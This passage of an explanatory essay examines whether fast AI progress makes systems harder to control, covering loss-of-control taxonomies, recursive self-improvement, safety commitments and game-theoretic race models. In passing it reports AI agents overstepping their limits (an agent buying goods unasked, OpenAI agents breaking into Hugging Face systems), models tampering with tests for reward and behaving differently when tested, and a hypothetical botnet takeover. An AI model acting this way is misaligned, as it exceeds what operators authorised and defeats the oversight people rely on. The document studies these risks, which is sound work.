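# Whether rapid AI progress makes powerful systems harder to control, and what putting safety before profit would require

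## What control and putting safety before profit mean

Controlling artificial intelligence (AI) means being able to foresee, limit, correct and stop what an AI system does. Many AI researchers, and some of the people who run AI companies, believe that the technology is improving faster than people's ability to control it, and that commercial pressure keeps any one company from slowing down on its own. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI (now also known as SpaceXAI) all said within days of each other that AI development needs to slow down. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* listed the obstacles to a slowdown: rivalry between companies and between countries, the pursuit of profit, and resistance from President Donald Trump. Sceptics regard such warnings as marketing. Other critics take the danger seriously but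 think the companies' proposals are too weak.

### From training to agent

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It consists largely of a vast set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model typically predicts the next fragment of text across a huge body of data, and a training program adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the results, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring results more likely. Improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after pretraining, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that more than 100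 experts helped to prepare. One such technique lets a model use more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers.

Developers shape a model's behaviour by choosing the data and the scoring, rather than by writing the behaviour out line by line. The score is only a stand-in for what they want. A model that earns points when its code passes a set of tests can earn them by writing good code or by tampering with the tests, and both count as success unless somebody checks.

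A model becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, such as a browser or a command line, and let it carry out a task over many steps. The model writes an instruction, the surrounding software executes it and returns the result, and the model writes the next instruction. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a playbook for policymakers from the AI safety group Apollo Research, distinguish an agent's affordances (what its surroundings make possible) from its permissions (what its operators authorise). An agent that books travel might have a browser and a stored credit card but no permission to pay without asking. How well that restriction works depends on whether software enforces it or the model only receives it as a written instruction.

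### Alignment, control and loss of control

Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) explains how it differs from control. A perfectly aligned system would remain controllable, but a misaligned one might too, if strong enough safeguards surround it. For example, a model with a tendency to copy itself to other computers cannot do so from a machine with no network connection. Control can therefore still protect people after alignment has failed, but the safeguards then have to work against a system that may be trying to get around them.

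Control also involves more than obedience. Uuk and colleagues adopt a scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. At one end, a system follows orders literally, which is dangerous because people word their orders carelessly. In between, it applies common sense to an order or works out what the speaker probably meant. At the other end, it acts on its own estimate of what people would approve of, without waiting for a command. Moving away from literal obedience prevents some accidents but makes the system's behaviour harder to predict, so a developer has to trade one kind of safety for another.

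Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably limit, correct or stop an AI system. Official definitions differ on how severe the loss must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report was stricter, requiring systems to be outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues point out that, read literally, the European definition already covers things that have happened, while the report's definition would exclude the systems on the market when they wrote.

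Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to find out what researchers usually mean by loss of control. They found 40 scenarios, only 12 of which were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They rated those 12 by severity (how many people the event harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). This produced a taxonomy with three degrees of loss of control.

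- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. A user told OpenAI's agent Operator to find the cheapest option, and it went ahead and bought the goods without asking.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one scenario an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until staff manage to pull the systems offline. For a patient, that is a cancelled operation.
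- Strict loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent, as with human extinction. No ordinary mishap resembles it. Stix and colleagues illustrate harm on this scale with a nuclear winter that brings a long collapse of agriculture; in daily life, the shops run out of food and nobody can restock them.

Deviation becomes Bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage. Stix and colleagues got this figure by adjusting for inflation the $1 billion threshold that the US government adopted in 2011 for deciding when a cyberattack on data counts as a national event. They do not regard Deviation as loss of control proper. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall under Bounded and four under Strict.

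The figures deserve some caution because Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so their chart cannot distinguish a short disaster from a milder, longer one. A money threshold can also miss warnings, since an incident that costs little may reveal a weakness that would be ruinous in a more capable system. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that some Deviations may be early signs of something worse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a scale that captures more of these warnings, because small incidents raise the level if they keep recurring. The scale runs from Level 0, with no warning signs anywhere, through signs confined to research settings (Level 1) and consistent patterns across several incidents in real use (Level 3), to Level 5, at which corrective measures no longer work.

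People can also lose control without any AI system resisting them. Uuk and colleagues describe a passive form of this loss, in which competitive pressure and trust in AI lead people to delegate important decisions until effective oversight becomes impractical. Their review of the evidence does not cover this form, and neither do most laboratory tests.

### Level and rate

People who worry about fast AI progress often treat two claims as one. The first is about the level of capability, which is how much a model can do at a given moment. This level claim is that more capable systems are harder to control. The second is about the rate of progress, which is how quickly that level rises from one model to the next. This rate claim is that the same capability is harder to control if it arrives sooner.

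Suppose that a developer could finish a certain model in either 2027 or 2030. Control is in doubt if the model requires more safety work than people have completed when it arrives. The level claim is that this model requires more safety work than a weaker one. The rate claim is that the amount of safety work completed depends on how much time has passed, so people would have done less of it if the same model arrived in 2027 than if it arrived in 2030. If safety work came automatically with capability, for instance because each new model did the research needed to secure it, the date of arrival would make no difference and the rate claim would be false.

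If only the level claim holds, slowing down postpones the trouble without reducing it, and the sensible course is to stop before capability reaches a certain level. The case for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the rise of capability without stopping it so that safety work can keep up, depends on the rate claim. Employees of frontier developers backed pacing in a public statement that had 1,134 signatories by late July 2026, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) makes both claims without separating them.

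Researchers could test the level claim by giving successive models the same opportunities to break a rule, under comparable safeguards, and recording how often each model does so and how much harm could follow. A rise from model to model would support the claim, and a steady fall would count against it. Raw incident counts are a poor substitute because people give more capable models more work and wider permissions. Even a good test can mislead. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so a model that follows the rule in a test may do so only because it recognises the test.

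Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception and the ability to replicate without help. They rated loss of control overall as "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious flaws. This rating grades the evidence and does not estimate how likely loss of control is. None of the studies did well on whether its findings carry over to real use. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025. They warn that weak evidence about systems at that level of capability does not limit what may be plausible for more capable ones. The review also leaves open whether control gets harder as capability increases, because finding deception in a model does not show that deception grows as models improve.

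The rate claim is harder to test because nobody can watch the same model arrive in two different years. Indirect evidence could come from measuring the delay between a new capability and a working safeguard against its misuse, or from comparing developers that reached similar capability after longer and shorter periods of preparation. It would also help to know which safety work needs calendar time, as building secure facilities and passing laws do, and which goes faster with more computing power. Bengio and colleagues observe that evidence about risks emerges slowly while capabilities rise quickly, which fits the rate claim but does not show how much safer a slower schedule would be.

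Faster AI progress threatens control only if safety work does not speed up by as much. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR's researchers credited much of the increase to help from AI itself. This is the beginning of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors, which then help to build the next ones. (Some writers reserve the term for a process without human intervention, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* does.) METR's estimate does not measure whether safety work has sped up by as much. A slowdown also helps only if researchers can make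 use of the extra time. Amodei thinks that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because that year's models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones.

### The parts of a safety-first commitment

A developer that puts safety before profit must at some point give up money it could have earned. A safety-first commitment is a promise to accept a stated commercial loss if a stated safety condition is not met. To bind the developer, the commitment needs a trigger, a costly action, a way for outsiders to check compliance, and a penalty for breaking it.

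Imagine a developer called Fernhill. It promises to delay its next model's release by 90 days if the model escapes from the test environment in more than one of 1,000 trials. An independent laboratory will confirm the planned release date in advance, run the trials and publish the number of escapes. If Fernhill breaks its promise, a trustee will give $500 million of Fernhill's money to a public research fund.

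Without a specific trigger, Fernhill would be promising only to wait "if the model is unsafe". Four escapes in 1,000 trials wouldn't oblige it to wait, because its managers could call four a small number. A promise that doesn't specify when the delay ends binds the company just as little. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this complaint about the delay Anthropic announced in November 2026, which lasts until Anthropic is satisfied with its own work.

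A company can drop the costly part of a safety promise while the promise still sounds strict. Fernhill might offer an extra internal review instead of the 90 days, or postpone a model that its engineers couldn't have finished sooner anyway. A delay is a sacrifice only if the company would otherwise have released the model sooner, and outsiders seldom know whether it would have.

Without the independent laboratory, Fernhill would run the trials itself and announce that the model had passed. The announcement might be true, but a customer or regulator couldn't tell. One proposed solution is an embedded evaluator, an independent assessor who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, said that until companies make their measures firm and public, independent audits remain "voluntarily-provided,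 company-controlled", according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times.

That leaves the penalty. If no trustee holds any money, Fernhill can break its promise or rewrite it a week before the release. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in 2025 that Anthropic had dropped part of a 2023 promise, and a spokesperson replied that the earlier text was "outdated". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory tests and audits but worries that they will lack "teeth". Penalties can also come from outside the courts. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, contends that job candidates, and sometimes customers, reward companies for responsible practices, and that rivals respond. If he is right, a developer that breaks a promise could lose staff and sales. The size of that loss is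 uncertain, and a breach damages a developer's reputation only if people find out about it.

### The companies and the chronology

Frontier developers are companies that train frontier models. In a February 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei counted Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among them, "perhaps" Meta and xAI, and possibly the Chinese company DeepSeek. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, which can pay for AI research. OpenAI depends heavily on its own applications, especially ChatGPT, while Anthropic earned most of its 2025 revenue by selling other companies access to its models for use in their products, as Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* reported. xAI sells subscriptions to its chatbot Grok and access to the underlying models. A delayed model therefore directly hurts Anthropic's main business, whereas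 Google has other income.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its stock began trading publicly on 19 November 2026, after a share sale that raised $81 billion.

Five dates connect the best-known call for a pause with Anthropic's decision to delay its own training:

- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter, asks all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months.
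- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary promise to hold back models that its tests show to be too risky until it has adequate safeguards.
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI announces that its AI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, an event that heads the run of incidents in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.
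- September 2026: Amodei calls on the industry to pace the frontier and commits Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei announces that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

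## Why fast progress might weaken control

Anthropic's six-week delay makes its next model safer only if control depends on time. There are four main arguments for this rate claim: repairs take time, warnings may come too late to act on, slow overseers cannot react to fast systems, and AI that helps build AI may raise capability faster than safety.

### The gap between capability and control

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the worry as a subtraction:

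G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI(t) stands for the consequential things AI systems can do at time t, and C_control(t) for the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, monitor, restrict and interrupt those systems. If capability rises faster than control, the gap between them, G, grows.

A growing gap between capability and control does not by itself prove danger. If one scale could measure both, a developer might have capability at 40 and control at 70, then 60 and 80 a year later. The gap, capability minus control, would have grown from −30 to −20, but control would still be ahead. Another developer with capability at 90 and control at 70, both rising by ten points a year, would be unsafe from the start even though its gap never changed.

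No such scale exists, so Sienicki and Sienicki treat the formula as shorthand. They argue that, in practice, an assessor has to look at which actions people allow a system to take, what could follow, and whether anyone could step in. The arguments for the rate claim are reasons to expect G to grow, but they don't show how large it is today.

### Repairs take calendar time

Fernhill, the invented developer, finds that its newest model sometimes deletes customers' files to free up space. Its engineers need three months to trace the cause, retrain the model and check the result. If Fernhill releases a model every six months, the repair is ready three months before the next release. If it releases one every two months, by the time the repair is ready the next model is already with customers, probably with the same fault, and the one after it is half finished.

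Generations are a crude unit, though. If Fernhill released models three times as often and each improved a third as much, customers would get more frequent updates and little else would change. The important quantity is how far capability rises during the repair, which is the monthly rise multiplied by the number of months the repair takes.

Some safety work takes far longer than three months. One example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In 2025 Amodei wrote that researchers had spent several years trying to build the equivalent of an MRI scanner for AI models, and that AI as a whole was still ahead of their efforts.

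Leaving more time between models gives a developer more time to repair faults in one model before releasing the next. Suppose the file-deleting fault takes two months of ordinary use to appear and another three months to repair. On the six-month schedule, Fernhill fixes it before the next model comes out, but on the two-month schedule, two more models are out by then. Critics of slowing down can answer that many faults appear only in use, because no test covers everything that millions of customers will try, so a slower developer may just find its faults later. This is a good argument against holding a finished model back for a long time, but a weak one against leaving more time between models.

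The objection still holds for faults that exist only in more capable models. Researchers can't learn to detect deception from a model too weak to deceive anyone, however long they study it.

### Warnings that come too late

Governments often regulate a dangerous technology only after something has gone wrong. AI safety researchers use the term "warning shot" for a limited failure that reveals a larger danger. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who argued in 2021 that a warning shot leaves less time to change research and decisions if highly capable agents that can plan strategically follow soon afterwards.

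A legislature might need 18 months after an AI accident to put a working law in place. If much more dangerous systems arrive three years after the accident, the law will be in force 18 months before them. If faster progress brings those systems after one year, a law put in place just as quickly will come six months late.

AI Impacts, a research project, builds a broader argument in four steps:

1. Advancing AI may bring very rapid changes in technology and society.
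2. People need time to make choices that are better than random, so faster change leaves them with less control.
3. Events could move so fast that people play almost no part in them.
4. A future that people do not keep choosing is likely to be bad for them.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei described institutions as slow, comparing them to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He wrote that in four years, AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) worry that governments may act too late, but also that they may rush and pass restrictions that are too broad or that nobody can enforce.

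AI Impacts also lists objections to its own argument. One is that the argument would justify alarm about a wide range of technologies, including many that deserve none. Another is that it is unclear whether deliberate steering has contributed much to civilisation's survival so far. If societies have mostly got by without it, they lose little when they no longer have time to steer.

That weakens steps 3 and 4, which assume that people were steering in the first place. Step 2 holds up better, because AI Impacts counts ordinary things as control, such as noticing a problem and responding before it grows. Recalling cars with faulty brakes is control in this sense, and a recall takes time. The rate claim depends only on step 2, so people can accept it without believing that humanity is about to lose control of history.

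Institutions may also respond more to shocks than to elapsed time. Chan and colleagues allow that rapid progress could galvanise reform, in which case a few months of alarm might produce more legislation than a decade without it. But alarm speeds up only some of the work, because a new regulator still has to hire inspectors and learn what to inspect.

### Overseers slower than the system

AI Impacts points out that even perfect brakes are useless to a driver who has no time to react. A driver who needs one second to react travels about 14 metres before braking at 50 kilometres an hour, and about 28 metres at 100.

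Safety engineers use a method called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a matter of control. A controller monitors a process through sensors, compares the readings with a model of how the process behaves, and acts to keep the process within safe limits. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to AI. The method can identify hazards that arise when every component works as intended, such as those created by a delay in the control loop.

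If an agent issues one command a second and the employee overseeing it needs ten minutes to read its report and respond, the agent will have issued 600 commands by the time the employee responds. The employee can undo any reversible effects afterwards, but if a command would wipe a database that has no backup, the only protection is to foresee that command and block it. An overseer slower than the system therefore has to predict harmful commands that a faster overseer could react to. That requires a good understanding of the system, which Amodei said developers lacked.

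This argument gives limited support to the claim that fast progress weakens control. The agent issues one command a second whether its developers took two years to build it or ten. If the concern is how fast AI systems operate, the argument is about their level of capability. It applies to the rate of progress only if the process being controlled is AI development itself, with developers and regulators as the slow controllers. That extension is plausible, but Barrett and colleagues did not test it. They studied systems already in operation, left out AI that improves itself, and took no position on whether anyone should train more capable models.

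Automatic safeguards can reject a forbidden command in milliseconds, so no human has to keep up. Chan and colleagues add that a company can monitor AI agents continuously, which would be impractical or unacceptable with human staff. These safeguards work well against dangers that someone has described in advance, but people still have to predict those dangers to write the rules. An AI monitor could judge cases that no rule covers, but people would then have to check that the monitor is reliable, and check again whenever it changes. A blunt rule, such as denying an agent any network connection, requires less foresight but makes the agent much less useful.

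### AI that helps to build AI

Recursive self-improvement could make all these delays worse. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when it would make progress keep speeding up even if developers added no more staff, chips or other outside inputs. Full automation of AI research would not guarantee this, because progress could still slow down if new ideas became harder to find.

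Their model centres on algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to reach a given level of capability. Better algorithms produce more capable AI systems, which help find better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if a 1% rise in efficiency increases the pace of further improvement by more than 1%. If efficiency doubles but each year's improvement rises only by half, the percentage growth rate falls and the process dies out.

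To compare this condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as a product of three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort from capability × gain in capability from efficiency > 1

They put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each been roughly tripling every year. They put the gain in capability from efficiency at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many AI tests. The remaining quantity must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

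On these figures, a year's tripling of efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For efficiency to keep growing at that rate without extra staff or chips, those seven points alone would have to roughly triple research effort. The threshold is therefore a gain in research effort of about 15% per point, compounded.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, AI gave engineers no clear benefit. In a later survey, published with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% per point, compounded, which is well below the 15% threshold. Reaching it would have required a reported gain of roughly tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback is not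 yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be strengthening.

"Not yet" is only a reasonable best guess, because changing one input can reverse it. Their survey of the evidence includes an estimate by Anson Ho, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, that algorithmic efficiency across the whole training process rises tenfold a year. Using tenfold instead of threefold, with nothing else changed, lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Other corrections would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If this means total research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort yields less.

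Bottlenecks could also cut an acceleration short. If a training run costs $100 million, split evenly between two steps, and AI makes one step ten times cheaper, the total drops to $55 million. Further improvements to that step cannot bring the total below $50 million. Cunningham and colleagues call these brief accelerations growth spurts, and consider them likely because AI will help with some parts of research more than others. Shortages of data, of computing power for experiments, or of human judgement about which ideas to pursue could have a similar effect.

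Control could suffer long before any of this became self-sustaining, however, if AI sped up capability research more than safety research. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to advance soonest on tasks with easily checked results, such as writing faster code. Chan and colleagues point out that safety is harder to measure, partly because a model that hides its misbehaviour can look like one that behaves well. Automated researchers would also produce more code and decisions for people to review, while those people might lose the hands-on knowledge they need to spot errors.

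But better AI also speeds up safety work. Agents leave detailed records that reviewers can search, and agents can take over routine tasks so that researchers have more time for oversight. Companies might use that time to make AI more capable instead.

Suppose Fernhill's three-month repair consists of two months of coding and retraining, then a month of watching the model in use to see whether the fault returns. If AI makes the coding and retraining ten times faster, the repair takes 1.2 months. With a new model every two months, Fernhill is then 0.6 of a generation behind instead of 1.5. If AI also halves the time between models, Fernhill is 1.2 generations behind. The result depends on whether AI speeds up repairs or new models more, and there is little evidence about that. Chan and colleagues note that it is unclear whether AI has raised the productivity of safety teams as much as that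 of other teams, and urge companies to find out.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

In his September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei relied mostly on the argument from recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it had become better at building its successors. He also cited the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to.

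The incident did little economic damage. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027, a swarm with the same misalignment and greater capability could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. His worry assumes that capability will rise quickly while alignment and safeguards stay roughly where they are.

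Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because that year's models could not yet act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying their alignment, he writes, would have been like investigating human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong and why. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster, if developers spend that time on alignment.

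The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what Amodei wants from the extra time: better-run operations, alignment work, progress in interpretability, and more thorough testing. He also wants time for the public to debate how society should use AI. In his November follow-up, he rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back if something looks wrong.

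Some people who share his worry think a year or two is far too little. Lifland (2026) believes that making the risk very small would take many years. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI might develop, he doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align AI far more capable than people, even if AI speeds up their work. thezvi accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but doubts that competent operations and moderate caution will be enough for later ones.

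Amodei's point about 2023 also complicates his own proposal, because the models of 2026 may likewise be too weak for researchers to learn from them about the systems that worry Lifland. If so, one long delay now would help less than several shorter delays, each after a new kind of behaviour had appeared. Pacing allows for such delays, as long as developers keep doing it.

### Objections to slowing down

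*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* distinguishes people who think the danger is far-fetched from people who accept it and still oppose restraint. It asks the doubters what they would think of restraint if they changed their minds about the danger. This is useful for separating objections that would fail if the danger were real from those that would still hold.

People who think the danger is remote most often argue that AI will spread slowly, as earlier technologies did. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known defenders of this view. Chan and colleagues cite them among the researchers who have found or argued that impressive test results are hard to turn into productivity at work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report a similar point from sceptics, that even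 the most brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production before they change anything. Politics can slow the spread of AI further. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

Slow adoption gives institutions time to deal with harms that depend on adoption, such as job losses or a gradual habit of letting AI make important decisions. It offers much less protection against harms that begin inside an AI company. A developer can use a new model for AI research immediately, and an agent that escapes from a test could cause harm before any customer adopts it. The botnet Amodei describes would spread through computers that are already connected.

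A more technical worry is that a slowdown would let computing power build up for a later jump. Factories would keep making chips while developers trained fewer or smaller models, and when the limits ended, someone could use all the chips at once. Figures from Cunningham and colleagues suggest how big the jump might be. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, or roughly 11-fold in two years. If one developer's supply grew at the same rate during a two-year halt in training, its next model could gain about 16 index points from computing power alone, as large as the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

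Better algorithms might also accumulate before their effects appear. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large training runs. They illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and computing power. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising only efficiency to 40 leaves capability at 100, but then raising computing power to 40 increases capability to 1,600. So a limit on computing power could hold capability down very effectively, but suddenly lifting it could be dangerous because capability could jump.

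This objection is strong against a complete halt that ends abruptly. It is weaker against pacing, under which developers keep training models and use some of the new chips along the way. Raising the limit in small steps would also release the stored gains gradually. But a slowdown can end in unplanned ways, for example if one developer abandons it or a new government drops the policy, and the jump could still happen then.

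Rival states might not wait either. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The Indian Express reported that Amodei insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supports restricting exports of advanced chips to China.

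If the United States slowed down alone, a 12-month lead would let it delay for up to 12 months without being overtaken, provided that its rival didn't speed up. Alberto thinks that China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the Western lead. Lifland thinks that the American lead is much shorter than the many years that safety requires, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing to China.

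Rendall and colleagues question whether racing is the safe alternative. At most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. A race could also raise the risk of war, because each side would fear that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. The United States and China could both lose control of the systems they build, and finishing first would not protect against that. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so an American sprint could provoke it to start. That judgement could quickly become outdated. If China did start to race, a long American slowdown would be much harder to defend, but the winner would still have to control its system.

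## Mathematical models of competition between developers

A company that fears a disaster can still cut its precautions against it if it expects a less careful rival to finish first. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show how far a company would cut them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) applies game theory to a race to build the first very powerful AI. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute first released the paper as a technical report, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016.

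### A race between two teams

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so taking more precautions lowers the score. The team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner's level of safety is s, the AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the precautions the other teams took.

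A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that Fernhill has one rival, that both know each other's capability, and that Fernhill leads by Δ. If Fernhill chooses safety s, the rival can overtake it only by dropping its own safety to just below s − Δ. The rival therefore compares two payoffs:

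overtaking: s − Δ

staying behind: s(1 − e)

If it overtakes, it wins with a less careful AI, which succeeds with probability s − Δ. If it stays behind, Fernhill's AI succeeds with probability s, and the rival values that success at 1 − e. Overtaking pays more whenever s is greater than Δ/e. To stay ahead, Fernhill has to remove the temptation, so it chooses

s = Δ/e if Δ is smaller than e, and s = 1 otherwise.

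With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, Fernhill chooses s = 0.4 and runs a 60% risk of disaster. The rival would get 0.2 by overtaking and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by staying behind, so it has no reason to overtake. If enmity is only 0.25, Fernhill can choose s = 0.8, and the risk drops to 20%.

This leaves both companies worse off. If Fernhill could take every precaution and still win, its payoff would be 1 and its rival's 0.5, instead of 0.4 and 0.2. But if Fernhill did take every precaution, the rival could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.8, and would do so because its payoff would be almost 0.8 instead of 0.5. Fernhill knows this, so it cuts safety first, even though it understands the danger perfectly and would hate the outcome.

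In this model, close races are dangerous, and a longer lead reduces the danger. When enmity is 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough for total safety.

The model's two most important assumptions are that every precaution slows a team down and that the teams choose only once, so neither can watch the other and respond. It also leaves out time. A team picks its safety level from known options, whereas much real safety work consists of discovering things nobody yet knows. The model therefore explains how competition could weaken safety, but it can't show whether slower progress would strengthen it.

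### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the risk before anyone knows who will lead. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, differences in capability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by cutting safety. The table gives the results of their formulas for three examples.

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 |
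|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 42% |

The risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close behind. Whether teams should know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the circumstances, since secrecy between teams is safer in the first example and openness is safer in the last.

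Extra teams always raise the risk when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, or when every team knows every team's capability. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can lower the risk. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two teams to five cuts it from about 2% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks with safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

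### The price of waiting a month

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, models competition over time. Three developers pass through a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes a fixed share of its computing power to capability research and 5% to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any of the three wipes out what all of them stand to gain.

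Gan's model assumes that safety knowledge builds up month by month and makes every later stage less dangerous. In the baseline, one year of safety research cuts the later monthly rate of catastrophe by almost two thirds. The model therefore builds in the claim that rapid progress makes powerful systems harder to control. If safety research produced no knowledge, going slower would only prolong the danger, and Gan finds that developers would then have no reason to slow down, even under a joint rule.

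The main question is how much safer a month's delay must make the world before a developer accepts it. Gan measures this benefit by the fall in cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards over the whole period. Suppose Fernhill is one of the three developers. Waiting a month costs it 0.25% because its profits arrive later and another 2.5% because it becomes less likely to win the commercial prize, for a total of 2.75%. But Fernhill is only one of three sources of danger, so its delay removes just a third of the hazard that a delay by all three would remove. Waiting is therefore worthwhile for Fernhill only if a month's delay by everyone would remove at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

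If one rule slows all three developers equally, nobody's chance of winning changes. The delay then costs only the 0.25%, and it is worthwhile at a hurdle 33 times lower. Gan splits the higher hurdle into three parts:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π = r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π = 0.25% + 0.50% + 7.5%

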